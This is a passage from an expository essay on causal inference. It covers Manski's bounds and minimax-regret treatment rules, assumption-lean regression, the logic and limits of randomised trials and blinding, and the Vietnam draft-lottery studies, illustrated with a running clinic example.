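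Without the records, the effect could be anything from −1 to 1. The records always halve that range, because they show one of each patient's two potential outcomes. More patients would reduce chance error in the ends of the range but not its width. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) adds that, without further assumptions, the range always includes zero. The records can never rule out that each patient would have had the same outcome either way, so without a further assumption they cannot show whether the treatment helps or harms.

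Even the range in the top row depends on assumptions. We assume that the 30 recoveries among treated patients are outcomes under the treatment (consistency). We also assume that patients don't affect one another's outcomes (no interference), so the treated patients would have had the same outcomes in a clinic where everybody was treated. If patients could affect one another in any way, we would have no observations of a fully treated or fully untreated clinic, and the range would again be −1 to 1. The calculation also needs correct records and an outcome with known limits. Recovery has them by definition, but for an outcome such as earnings the researcher must assume a maximum, and a higher maximum gives a wider range.

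### Deciding with a range

A range from −0.4 to 0.6 does not settle whether the clinic should treat its next patients, even if the clinic assumes they resemble the recorded ones. Manski turns to decision theory to make this choice. The regret of a choice is the gap between the best result possible in the circumstances and the result the choice achieves. The minimax-regret rule selects the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

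If the clinic treats everybody and the effect is −0.4, the regret is 0.4. If it treats nobody and the effect is 0.6, the regret is 0.6. It could also draw lots and treat a fraction of the patients, δ. Its regret is then (1 − δ) × 0.6 if the effect is 0.6, and δ × 0.4 if the effect is −0.4. Raising δ lowers one figure and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

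δ = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6.

The clinic should treat 60 per cent of its patients. Its largest possible regret is then 0.24, well below what it risks by treating everybody or nobody. Manski compares this to an investor spreading money over several assets.

Many people think it is unfair to use a lottery to treat patients with the same complaint differently. Manski replies that every patient has the same chance of treatment beforehand, though he concedes that they end up with different care. The lottery also produces a randomised experiment, so the clinic can revise the fraction it treats as results come in. A doctor with a single patient must either treat or not, and under minimax regret she would treat, because the maximum regret is 0.4 if she does and 0.6 if she doesn't.

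Other reasonable rules give a different answer. The maximin rule compares the worst recovery rate each option could produce, which is 0.3 with the treatment and 0.2 without, so it favors treating everybody. A Bayesian who spreads her probability evenly over the range expects an effect of 0.1 and would also treat everybody. The clinic has avoided a doubtful assumption about its patients, but its decision now depends on a rule for choosing under ignorance, which is also open to dispute.

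Manski stresses that stronger assumptions reduce regret only if they are true. If the clinic assumes that the treated patients had better prospects to begin with, its range for the treatment effect becomes −0.4 to 0.2. Under minimax regret, it would then treat a third of patients, and the largest regret appears to fall to about 0.13. But if the assumption is false and the effect is really 0.6, treating only a third gives a regret of 0.4, which is worse than the 0.24 the clinic risked without the assumption.

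Manski does add assumptions when he thinks they are widely credible. Cancer drug trials often compare no drug with the highest tolerable dose, so they provide no direct evidence about doses in between. He assumes that a higher dose never makes the drug less effective against the disease and never prevents an adverse reaction that a lower dose would cause.

Suppose a trial finds that 60 per cent of patients stay ill with no drug and 20 per cent with the full dose, and that adverse reactions affect nobody without the drug and 30 per cent at the full dose. If we assume that a higher dose never increases illness or reduces adverse reactions, then at half the dose between 20 and 60 per cent would stay ill and between 0 and 30 per cent would have a reaction. If both outcomes are equally bad, the half dose could be much better or much worse than the full dose, and a health service following minimax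 regret would give it to 43 per cent of patients. Without the assumption, the trial would not limit the possible outcomes at half the dose. Manski grants that the assumption can fail if the disease and the adverse reactions interact biologically.

### Limits of the probability argument

The probability argument can rank two sets of assumptions only when one includes or entails the other. Exchangeability entails that the treated were no worse prospects than the untreated, so that weaker claim is at least as probable. But exchangeability and "the treatment never harms" can each be true without the other, so the argument cannot rank them. Nor can it rank a study that adjusts for severity against one that uses a lottery as an instrument. The first relies on having recorded everything that matters, and the second assumes that the lottery affects outcomes only through treatment. To choose between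 them, we have to ask which assumption is more believable at this clinic.

How secure a conclusion is depends on how probable its assumptions are as well as how many there are. Ten independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.95, have a joint probability of 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. Relying on all ten is therefore riskier than relying on a single assumption with a probability of 0.7, but safer than relying on a single assumption with a probability of 0.5.

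The joint probability of the ten premises, each with probability 0.95, also depends on how they are related. It is 0.95 if they are all true or all false, and 0.5 if no two can be false at once. Premises are often true or false together. For example, if several depend on whether the clinic ran its lottery honestly, a check on the lottery supports them all. The number of premises is also partly a matter of style, as with the lottery theorem, since anyone can merge ten premises into one with the word "and".

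The argument also compares premises for the same conclusion, but weaker premises usually support a weaker conclusion. We can be certain that an effect is between −1 and 1, but knowing this is useless. A researcher who is 60 per cent confident in exchangeability can report an effect of 0.2 with that much confidence, or a range of −0.4 to 0.6 with much more. The range is safer because it excludes less, but whether the extra safety is worth having depends on how the result will be used. If the treatment is expensive and worthwhile only for an effect above 0.1, neither a range of −0.4 to 0.6 nor one of 0 to 0.2 is enough to decide whether to use it. If the treatment is cheap and harmless, the clinic may only need to know that the effect is not below zero.

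I think the objection Manski heard from the economist Jerry Hausman in 1988 has some force here. "You can't give the client a bound," Hausman told him. "The client needs a point." The objection is weak as a claim about what people can understand, since surveys show that most people can make sensible probabilistic predictions. But a client may reasonably want to know which values in the range are more likely, and the range alone doesn't show that. A Bayesian can answer that question, but only by assuming a probability distribution that others may not share.

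### A precise answer to a different question

Researchers can also keep their assumptions weak and their answer precise by changing what they estimate. Manski accuses design-based economists of doing this. They rely on random or nearly random assignment instead of a model of how people behave, and when they cannot credibly estimate the effect they care about, he writes, they "change the objective" and estimate one that nobody needed. For example, comparing people on either side of a cut-off gives the effect only for those close to it. He mainly criticizes the local average treatment effect, which covers only the compliers. He quotes the statistician John Tukey's preference for "an approximate answer to the right question" over an exact answer to the wrong one.

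The clinic's lottery shows what the approximate answer would look like. The treatment raised recovery by 0.2 among compliers, who were half of the patients. Another 10 per cent were always-takers, who recovered at a rate of 0.5 with the treatment and might have recovered at any rate without it. The remaining 40 per cent were never-takers, who recovered at a rate of 0.5 without the treatment and might have recovered at any rate with it. The average effect over all patients is therefore

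0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (between −0.5 and 0.5) + 0.4 × (between −0.5 and 0.5),

which lies between −0.15 and 0.35. So the assumptions that fix the compliers' effect at 0.2 do not establish whether treating everybody would do any good.

The complaint is fair against a researcher who reports 0.2 as "the effect of the treatment", but it doesn't always apply, because some decisions concern a subgroup. Manski's own example is Angrist's use of the draft lottery to study whether the American government had adequately compensated its veterans, which is a question about the people who served, not the whole population. Since both results follow from the same assumptions, a researcher can also report 0.2 for the compliers alongside −0.15 to 0.35 for everybody.

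### Assumption-lean statistics

Statisticians have a related programme, called "assumption-lean", for regression, the standard method of fitting a line or curve that relates an outcome to several recorded characteristics. Textbook regression assumes that the fitted formula is correct, but analysts commonly use it when they know the formula is wrong.

In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) fit a straight line without assuming that the true relationship is straight. They estimate the line that would best fit the whole population. They assume only that the observations are independent draws from one population, and they acknowledge in a footnote that even this is often unrealistic.

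Dropping the assumption that the model is correct can change a result. In data on 10,000 people arrested in one American city, the conventional method showed a clear link between a person's age when first charged and the number of charges in the latest arrest (p = 0.001). When Berk and colleagues calculated the uncertainty without that assumption, the standard error more than doubled and the link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.19).

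The drawback is that the slope now describes the best-fitting line, which depends on who is in the data. Suppose an outcome equals the square of a characteristic x. Among people spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best line has a slope of 1. Among people spread evenly between x = 1 and x = 2, it has a slope of 3, although both groups lie on the same curve. Berk and colleagues warn that an analyst could similarly conclude that education raises men's and women's pay by different amounts, when the two groups only differ in how much education they have.

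Vansteelandt and Dukes (2022), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, argue that modelling assumptions are nearly always a mathematical convenience and that an analysis should draw its information from the data alone. They start by choosing an estimand, the quantity to estimate. It must make sense whether or not any model is correct, and it must equal the familiar regression coefficient when the model is correct. They then use machine learning in place of the model's formula.

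For a treatment that people either have or don't have, their estimand is a weighted average of the differences in outcome between treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics. The weight is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of treatment for people with those characteristics. It is largest when p is one half and zero when everybody or nobody has the treatment, so groups that offer no comparison drop out. In a simulation with 50 people, 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the target 87.3 per cent of the time with an existing method and 94.9 per cent of the time with theirs.

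The journal printed the paper with comments from other statisticians, and several of them raised Manski's complaint in another form. Mats Stensrud and Aaron Sarvet gave an example in which the average treatment effect is zero and the estimand is not. In a version for the clinic, half the patients are mild cases, whose chance of recovery the treatment raises by 0.2, and half are severe cases, whose chance it lowers by 0.2. If doctors treat half of the mild cases and a tenth of the severe ones, the weights are 0.25 and 0.09, and the estimand is

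(0.25 × 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2) / (0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.09.

If they reverse their habits, it becomes −0.09, even though the treatment's effect on each person stays the same. Stensrud and Sarvet regard bounds as the classical assumption-lean approach, because bounds keep the question the same and allow a wider range of answers. Vanessa Didelez added that very wide intervals are useful because they correctly indicate that the data contain too little information about the question.

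Vansteelandt and Dukes answered that any single number is a poor summary when a treatment helps some people and harms others. They accept that the average treatment effect is generally preferable when everyone could feasibly receive either option. But for exposures such as obesity, they think an average over the whole population includes people for whom the comparison is unrealistic, and their weights give these people less influence. This is a reasonable defence of the estimand, though it rests on a judgement about which people matter, and the data cannot supply that judgement.

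Other commentators found assumptions that the programme had made harder to see. The method needs its machine-learning estimates to approach the truth fast enough as the sample grows. Blair Bilodeau showed that the theory's conditions exclude many standard neural networks and random forests. Elizabeth Ogburn and colleagues reran the paper's own analysis and found the estimates sensitive to the algorithms' settings. Dong, Gao and Linton (2022) asked why anyone would bother with the regression model if flexible methods can estimate everything it describes. In practice, Ogburn and colleagues worried more about an unrecorded common cause of exposure and outcome, which no refinement of the regression formula can fix.

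Ian Hunt objected to the suggestion that methods with fewer assumptions are more honest. He argued that an assumption nobody can prove is still honest if the analyst discloses it. He extended Cartwright's slogan about causes to "no assumptions in, no inductions out", because he thought analysts must risk unproven assumptions to get beyond the data.

Berk and colleagues write that a causal claim from an observational study requires a correct model, not just a best approximation, of either the outcome or who gets the treatment. The model must include every relevant variable, and the analyst must know which of the two models is correct. In a randomised experiment, the coefficient on the treatment equals the average treatment effect in a large sample, however wrong the regression formula is.

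## How few assumptions does a randomised experiment need?

A randomised experiment can give a sound causal conclusion even if the regression formula is wrong, because the researcher assigned treatment at random and knows how each patient came to be treated. She doesn't need to list the causes of recovery or explain how doctors choose treatments. Randomised trials are therefore the model for research that aims to make as few assumptions as possible. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) notes their "very special place" in the potential-outcomes literature, where researchers often analyse other studies as if they approximated an experiment.

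### Probabilities from the draw

Ronald Fisher, a statistician who worked on agricultural trials, and Jerzy Neyman laid the foundations for analysing randomised experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. Both considered what would have happened if the same lottery had assigned the same people differently.

Suppose the clinic chose 50 of its 100 patients at random for treatment, and 30 of them recovered, compared with 20 of the untreated 50. Fisher's method starts from the hypothesis that the treatment makes no difference to any patient. If that is true, each patient's outcome would have been the same whatever the draw, so the researcher can fill in every missing potential outcome. She can then work out the gap in recovery rates for each of the roughly 10 to the power of 29 ways of choosing 50 patients from 100. About 7 per cent of them give a gap of at least 0.2 in either direction. That figure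 comes from the random draw, which the clinic ran itself, and doesn't depend on any model of how recovery varies among patients.

If the researcher rejects Fisher's hypothesis, she can conclude that the draw made a difference to at least one patient. This requires little beyond an honest lottery and complete records, and it holds even if patients affect one another. But the draw might have worked through the nurses' expectations, or through a letter that prompted patients to rest. To conclude that the treatment made the difference, she must also assume the exclusion restriction, which says that the draw affected patients only through the treatment.

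Neyman's question was about the average. In a fair draw, every patient is equally likely to land in the treated group. Averaged over all possible draws, the treated group's mean outcome therefore equals the mean of Y(1) for all 100 patients, and the untreated group's equals the mean of Y(0). So

average over draws of (treated mean − untreated mean) = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased. Exchangeability, a guess when doctors chose the patients, now follows from the procedure.

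Neyman also showed how to estimate how far the result of a single draw is likely to be from the true average effect. The researcher divides the variance of the outcomes in each group by the group's size and adds the two results. For the clinic this gives 0.24/50 + 0.24/50 = 0.0096, and the square root is the standard error of about 0.1 mentioned earlier. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, this estimate of the variance is right on average. If effects differ, the true variance is smaller by an amount that nobody can calculate without seeing both potential outcomes of the same patient. The estimate is then conservative, meaning that it is too large on average.

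### One draw is not the average of all draws

The economist Angus Deaton and Cartwright think that many people misread this result. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), Deaton and Cartwright treat each person's outcome as the sum of the treatment's effect on that person, if treated, and the contributions of all other causes. Subtracting the untreated group's mean from the treated group's mean gives

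difference in means = average effect on the treated + net imbalance of other causes.

The second term is the gap the groups would have shown if nobody had been treated. Randomisation makes it zero on average over all possible draws, but it may not be zero in any particular draw.

In a hypothetical trial, four patients, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, would score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a wellbeing scale without the treatment. The treatment adds 3 points to anyone's score, and the clinic picks two of the patients at random to receive it.

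| Treated | Treated mean | Untreated mean | Difference | Net imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben | 6 | 7 | −1 | −4 |
| Ann, Cara | 7 | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| Ann, Dan | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben, Cara | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben, Dan | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Cara, Dan | 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The six differences average exactly 3, the true effect, but only two of the six draws give that answer, and one makes a helpful treatment look harmful. The clinic sees only one row and can't tell whether its result is right.

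Deaton and Cartwright quote a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank that tells readers they can be confident of the true impact because randomisation has "eliminated all observed and unobserved factors". No single trial does this. Larger samples reduce the imbalance in other causes between the groups, but how large a sample has to be depends on what those causes are and how strongly they act.

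This complaint is fair against anyone who reports the estimate as the truth, but less so against a researcher who also reports the standard error, which already allows for unlucky draws. Deaton and Cartwright accept this, and say Fisher's real insight was that randomisation lets a researcher calculate the size of the error.

They also argue that the calculation often goes wrong in practice. Fisher's method can test whether a treatment affects nobody, but not whether its average effect is zero, because a treatment with no average effect may still help some people and harm others, so the missing outcomes can't be filled in. For averages, researchers use approximations that break down when a few people respond enormously, as with spending on healthcare or profits from small loans. Deaton and Cartwright simulated a treatment whose true average effect was zero but which gave a few people very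 large gains. Standard tests gave false positives 14 per cent of the time with 25 people in each group, and 6 per cent of the time with 500. They also cite the economist Alwyn Young, who applied Fisher's method to data from 53 experimental papers in leading economics journals. For 30 to 40 per cent of the effects that the papers reported as significant, he could not reject the hypothesis that the treatment affected nobody.

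### Fisher against Gosset

A researcher who knows something about her patients can do better than a plain lottery. Suppose she knows that Ann and Ben are the sicker pair. She can toss one coin to choose between them and another to choose between Cara and Dan. Fisher called this blocking. It rules out the first and last rows of the table, so the estimate is 1, 3, 3 or 5. The average is still 3, and the estimate always has the right sign.

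William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery who published as "Student", went further and argued for choosing the allocation deliberately. If the clinic knew all four scores, it could treat Ann and Dan and get exactly 3. Deaton and Cartwright think Gosset was right about precision, and that Fisher won because only randomisation provides a sound basis for judging whether a result is due to chance. If the clinic is wrong about the scores, a deliberate allocation gives it no probabilities for quantifying its uncertainty.

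The lottery also prevents bias from the people who run the trial. Austin Bradford Hill used randomisation in the first randomised trial in medicine, of the antibiotic streptomycin, because it stopped doctors from selecting patients according to how badly they seemed to need the drug. Any scheme that left the doctors no discretion would also have prevented this.

### After the draw

Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the moment of assignment, but it does not guarantee any of the several auxiliary assumptions about what happens afterwards.

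One assumption is no interference, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Deaton (2019), in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, writes that trials in development economics routinely assume this and that the assumption is "routinely violated", for example in projects on sanitation and deworming. If treated children stop passing worms to their untreated classmates, the untreated group also improves, and the difference between the groups understates the drug's effect. The assumption can also hold in a trial but fail in the policy that follows. Deaton and Cartwright imagine a fertiliser trial that raises the yields and incomes of a few cocoa farmers. If every cocoa farmer adopts the method, the price of cocoa falls and farmers' incomes may fall too.

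Another assumption is that the draw affects the outcome only through the treatment. This can fail if the two groups see differently trained staff, attend at different times of day or receive different care later on. Patients may also decline the treatment they draw, in which case the clinic estimates the effect of offering the treatment rather than of receiving it.

The conclusion also rests on the assumption that dropout doesn't bias the comparison. Suppose the treatment does nothing and 25 of the 50 patients in each group recover, but ten of the treated patients who are still ill stop attending. The clinic then records 25 recoveries among 40 treated patients, a rate of 0.625 against 0.5 in the other group, so the treatment seems to help. The clinic can avoid assuming anything about the ten by calculating bounds. Anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the treated group's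 rate lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the difference between the groups lies between 0 and 0.2.

The treatment must also be the same in use as it was in the trial. The economist Jean Drèze told Deaton and Cartwright that when a foreign agency with "heavy boots and deep pockets" administers a treatment, a lot tends to happen besides the treatment. In parallel trials in Kenya, the same intervention had smaller effects when the government delivered it than when a charity did. What people receive without the treatment can also differ. Trials in several countries found that a package of livestock, training and support raised the living standards of very poor households. A trial in South India did not find this, because households in its comparison group could get much the same benefits from other sources.

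Finally, the lottery must be truly random, and the staff who enrol patients must not know the next result, or they can steer particular patients into the group they prefer. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, judged that only 2 of 16 trials had generated their random sequence adequately and only 6 had concealed it adequately.

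### Blinding

Blinding keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. This protects the "no side effects" premise, in the sense of the exclusion restriction, because a draw whose result nobody knows can hardly affect recovery through hope, disappointment or extra attention. Deaton and Cartwright compare a lack of blinding to a failure of the exclusion restriction.

Blinding patients and staff serves a different purpose from blinding assessors. Patients who know they have the new drug may feel better because they expect to, and staff who know may give them more care. In both cases the patient's health may really change, so an unblinded trial measures the effect of the drug together with the effect of knowing about it. A clinic that will prescribe the drug openly may want that combined figure, though it is little use for learning what the drug does chemically. Assessors who know may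 record an improvement that hasn't happened, which is an error whatever the clinic wants to learn.

Blinding often fails even when researchers attempt it. In a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, side effects broke the blinding for nearly half of the women on the hormones but for only a small percentage of those on the placebo. The problem is extreme with psychedelic drugs, because few people mistake a strong dose for a placebo. Psychotherapy and surgery are hard to disguise at all.

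The best evidence on assessors comes from trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes and 4,391 patients. The odds of staying ill are the number of patients who stay ill divided by the number who recover. The odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the untreated group's, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times the blinded assessors', an exaggeration of 36 per cent.

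The unblinded assessors produced this bias by misjudging very few people. In the typical trial, reclassifying 3 per cent of the patients would have removed it. If the clinic's treatment does nothing and 25 of the 50 patients in each group stay ill, the odds ratio is 1. If an assessor then generously counts three of the ill patients in the treated group as recovered, the odds of staying ill in that group become 22/28, and the odds ratio falls to 0.79. Across the trials, unblinded assessors recorded 35 per cent fewer treatment failures than blinded ones among patients who had the new treatment, but only 18 per cent fewer in the comparison groups.

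The 2013 review covered 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, that used scores such as ratings of severity. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68 per cent, with a plausible range of 14 to 230 per cent. Most outcomes in both reviews required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. There is little reason to expect the same bias in a count of deaths.

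Several of the same researchers later got a different result using another method. The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), compared blinded with unblinded trials within 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of one question. The 1,153 trials showed no average difference in estimated effect, whether the people who knew the treatment were patients, staff or assessors. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) then pooled 47 studies of both kinds. The table gives the ratio of the unblinded odds ratio to the blinded one, so a figure below 1 means that a lack of blinding makes the treatment look better.

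| Who knew | Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Same patients, 21 trials | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 | Hróbjartsson and colleagues |
| Assessors | Within trials, 83 trials | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 | Pitre and colleagues |
| Assessors | Different trials, 1,579 trials | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 | Pitre and colleagues |
| Assessors | Different trials, 46 meta-analyses | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 | Moustgaard and colleagues |
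| Patients | Different trials, 1,011 trials | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.96 | Pitre and colleagues |
| Patients | Different trials, 18 meta-analyses | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 | Moustgaard and colleagues |

*Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* also reports a bias in 224 trials of dental and other oral treatments. Effects were 0.19 standard deviations larger in trials that did not blind both patients and assessors.

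The disagreement about assessors is real, since 0.64 lies well outside the MetaBLIND interval. It probably arises partly because a comparison between different trials is an observational study. Nobody randomly assigned trials to be blinded or unblinded, and the two kinds may differ in size, in how well they were randomised and in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for several such differences one at a time, but they say leftover confounding may explain their result. They also grouped trials whose blinding was unclear with the unblinded ones, which would hide a bias if many of the unclear trials were blinded.

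The studies that judge the same patients twice avoid most of this, and I would trust them more about the effect of blinding assessors. But they cover an unusual set of trials, whose organisers chose to use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and their estimates of the bias vary widely, from 14 to 36 per cent for yes-or-no outcomes and 68 per cent for scores. The evidence about blinding patients is weaker, because most of it compares different trials and the MetaBLIND interval is compatible with a large bias in either direction.

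Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding. Deaton and Cartwright say researchers should judge case by case whether a lack of blinding introduces bias. That judgement depends on facts about the illness and the outcome, such as whether hope can change the outcome and whether an assessor has any discretion, so even a well-run trial rests partly on assumptions about its context.

### What known probabilities add

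People usually defend randomisation on the grounds that it makes exchangeability true. Pearl therefore sees no reason to treat trials as special, since a causal diagram can justify exchangeability in other studies. Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, reply that randomisation also lets the researcher know each person's exact chance of treatment, and that this is valuable even when exchangeability holds without randomisation.

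To use those chances, she counts each treated patient's outcome in inverse proportion to the patient's chance of treatment. In the clinic's example with severity, 40 patients had a mild illness and 60 a severe one, and the treatment did nothing. Suppose the clinic ran a lottery that gave mild cases a three-quarters chance of treatment and severe cases a one-third chance. Among the treated, 24 mild and 6 severe patients recovered. The estimated recovery rate if everybody had the treatment is

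(24 ÷ 3/4 + 6 ÷ 1/3) / 100 = (32 + 18) / 100 = 0.5.

Among the untreated, 8 mild and 12 severe patients recovered, and their chances of going untreated were 1/4 and 2/3, so the same calculation gives (32 + 18) / 100 = 0.5. The estimated effect is zero, which is correct. The researcher doesn't have to model how severity affects recovery.

Without the lottery, she must estimate the chances from the records. For a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, this again requires the smoothness assumption described earlier, that patients with similar values have similar prospects.

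Aronow and colleagues simulate an extreme case in which the treatment has no effect. They divide the range of a measured characteristic into narrow stripes, 100 times as many as there are people. The chances of treatment and of recovery are both 0.1 in one stripe and both 0.9 in the next, alternating across the range. The recovery rate is then 0.82 for treated people and 0.18 for untreated people, a spurious gap of 0.64. Comparing people with neighbouring values barely helps, because the nearest person is typically many stripes away. Adding people doesn't help either, because the stripes become narrower as the sample grows. But weighting people using their known chances of treatment gave a typical error of 0.028 with 1,000 people and 0.003 with 100,000.

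Few illnesses behave like that, but Aronow and colleagues point out that recommendation algorithms and similar systems often treat nearly identical people very differently. Companies that use these systems could avoid the difficulty by recording the probability with which the system chose each action.

If we know the assignment probabilities, we can also calculate an interval for the recovery rate that is valid at any sample size, without approximation. If the clinic tosses a fair coin for each of 100 patients and estimates a recovery rate of 0.6 with the treatment, the 95 per cent interval is 0.6 ± 0.27. The guarantee makes this interval about twice as wide as the usual approximate one.

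Deaton wrote in 2019 that trials can accomplish nothing that other methods cannot. Aronow and colleagues partly agree, because some natural experiments also have known probabilities of treatment. But they show that randomisation both supports a premise that researchers could otherwise assume and removes the need for a further assumption about how smoothly prospects vary. Their proofs still require consistency, full compliance, a complete record of outcomes and independently sampled participants, and they note that real trials rarely sample participants independently.

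### Convincing sceptics and building on what is known

Deaton and Cartwright agree that trials need minimal assumptions and little prior knowledge, but they think this has drawbacks as well as advantages. It helps when the audience distrusts the researcher. For example, a regulator has good reason to ignore a drug company's opinions about which patients would have recovered anyway, because the company has a financial interest in the results. Random assignment makes those opinions irrelevant. Abhijit Banerjee and other economists have formalised this idea. In their theory, an experimenter who cared only about her own beliefs would choose the most informative allocation, while one who had to satisfy an audience that could reject her premises would randomise.

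Discarding good prior knowledge can do harm. One of Deaton and Cartwright's examples is ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Its inventors, who understood the disease well, developed it by directed trial and error in the 1970s, and mortality fell from 80 to 20 per cent. They still felt obliged to run a randomised trial, with a design that favoured whichever treatment was succeeding. The one baby who received conventional care died, and the 11 who received ECMO lived. Others still thought a standard trial was necessary, and in that trial four of the ten babies on conventional care died, and none of the nine on ECMO.

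A sceptic could answer that other improvements in care may explain part of the early fall in deaths, and that one baby is a very small comparison group. Whether those doubts justified four more deaths depends on how much weight the knowledge of the disease deserved, and a rule that counts only randomised evidence gives that knowledge no weight.

They argue that the same rule would keep science from building on earlier findings. If a trial and an observational study disagree, researchers should find out why. The two may have studied different kinds of people, for example. Dismissing the observational study because it wasn't randomised leaves the disagreement unexplained. A trial reveals the average effect in its own sample but little about why the effect occurs, so predicting results elsewhere takes the kind of knowledge that the trial was designed to do without.

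Imbens (2018), in *Comments On*, a reply to their paper, is more optimistic. He sees randomised experiments as part of a "credibility revolution" that began in the late 1980s, when a group of labour economists started to pay close attention to what identified their estimates. He accepts that experiments are difficult to carry out and cannot answer some questions. But he thinks this change made empirical economics much better than it was before the mid-1980s, and he would be disappointed if the criticism moved economists away from it.

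The two sides disagree less about logic than about which mistake is now more common. Imbens worries about a return to studies that rest on unexamined assumptions, while Deaton and Cartwright worry about readers who assume a trial's result holds everywhere. Their objection is strongest against ranking evidence by method alone. It is weaker against randomisation itself, because a researcher can use what she knows to group similar subjects and randomise within each group, choose which outcomes to measure, and interpret the result. Deaton and Cartwright say they are not against trials, "only magical thinking about them", and that researchers usually describe randomisation correctly when pressed.

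## What happens when an intervention does have side effects?

Even a properly randomised treatment can change things the researcher never meant to change. *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four conditions that an intervention I on a cause X must meet to reveal X's effect on an outcome Y.

| Condition | How the clinic could break it |
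|---|---|
| I alone settles the value of X | Lottery winners decide for themselves whether to take the treatment |
| I affects Y only through X | Receiving a pill raises patients' hopes, and hope speeds recovery |
| Nothing that affects Y by another route also causes I | Doctors give the treatment to the mild cases |
| I leaves Y's other causes as they were | The clinic cancels physiotherapy to free staff for the treatment |

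A fat-handed intervention changes other causes of the outcome besides its target, as when painting the wall blue also released a vapour. Woodward's example is the placebo effect, in which being given a drug helps people recover although the drug itself does nothing.

Woodward admits that these conditions are themselves causal, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. He argues that they are still useful, because checking them requires knowing what else I does and what else affects Y, but not already knowing whether X causes Y. That is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it also means that a researcher who knows nothing about the other effects of her intervention cannot tell whether it was ideal.

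An instrument such as a lottery usually breaks the first condition because some people don't comply with it, and the theorem about compliers allows for that. But the theorem assumes that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. If it also affects the outcome in another way, the formula gives a biased estimate, and the bias is magnified when few people comply.

### The draft lottery

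Angrist (1990), in *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery*, estimated how military service affected American men's later earnings. The Defense Department called men up by lottery number until it reached a ceiling (195 for men born in 1950), and only men below the ceiling were "draft-eligible". Eligible and ineligible men had earned the same before the lottery. Afterwards, eligible white men earned 2 to 3 per cent less. Many eligible men never served and some ineligible men volunteered, so Angrist scaled up the gap and concluded that service cost white veterans about 15 per cent of their annual earnings in the early 1980s. His estimates for other men were too imprecise to show an effect either way.

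If the gap is 2.5 per cent, these figures imply that eligibility caused about one extra man in six to serve. Any effect the lottery number had on earnings other than through service is therefore multiplied by about six in the estimate.

Angrist assumed that lottery numbers affected earnings only through military service. He thought the most serious threat to this assumption was college, since students could get a deferment. If men with low numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft, and the extra schooling raised the eligible group's earnings by 0.5 per cent, then service must have lowered that group's earnings by 3 per cent and the earnings of those who served by 18 per cent. Ignoring the effect of schooling would therefore make service look less harmful than it was. In his defence, Angrist used this argument and earlier tests that had found no link between lottery numbers and characteristics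 other than veteran status.

The argument holds only if everyone who avoided the draft did so by improving his prospects. Kuziemko (2010), in *Did the Vietnam Draft Increase Human Capital Dispersion?*, distinguished "dodging up" into college from "dodging down", which meant becoming the kind of man the army rejected. Draft boards could reject men on physical, mental or moral grounds, and the moral standards were vague. In a survey that followed men from high school, white men whose lottery numbers carried a high risk of call-up were more likely to attend college the next year. Black and low-income men with high-risk numbers were, if anything, less likely to attend, and they reported more delinquency. If such behaviour lowered the eligible group's earnings by 0.5 per cent, the true earnings loss from service would be 12 per cent. The direction of the error therefore depends on who is dodging.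 Angrist's argument is strongest for white men, the group in his main result, because Kuziemko found that they dodged up.

Kuziemko also used the lottery of February 1972 to separate the effects of avoiding the draft from the effects of serving. Its numbers stopped mattering when an all-volunteer force replaced the draft in January 1973. Men whose numbers in that lottery put them at high risk of being drafted were still overrepresented in New York arrest records and Georgia prison records over the following twelve months.

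The same lottery provides a partial check on Angrist's result. It covered men born in 1953, and he found no clear difference in later earnings between white men in that group with low and high numbers. If the number alone had much effect on white men's earnings, a gap should have appeared. But President Nixon had abolished student deferments at the end of 1971, so these men had lost the main reason to enroll in college to avoid the draft. The check therefore provides little evidence about Angrist's concern that the lottery affected earnings through college.

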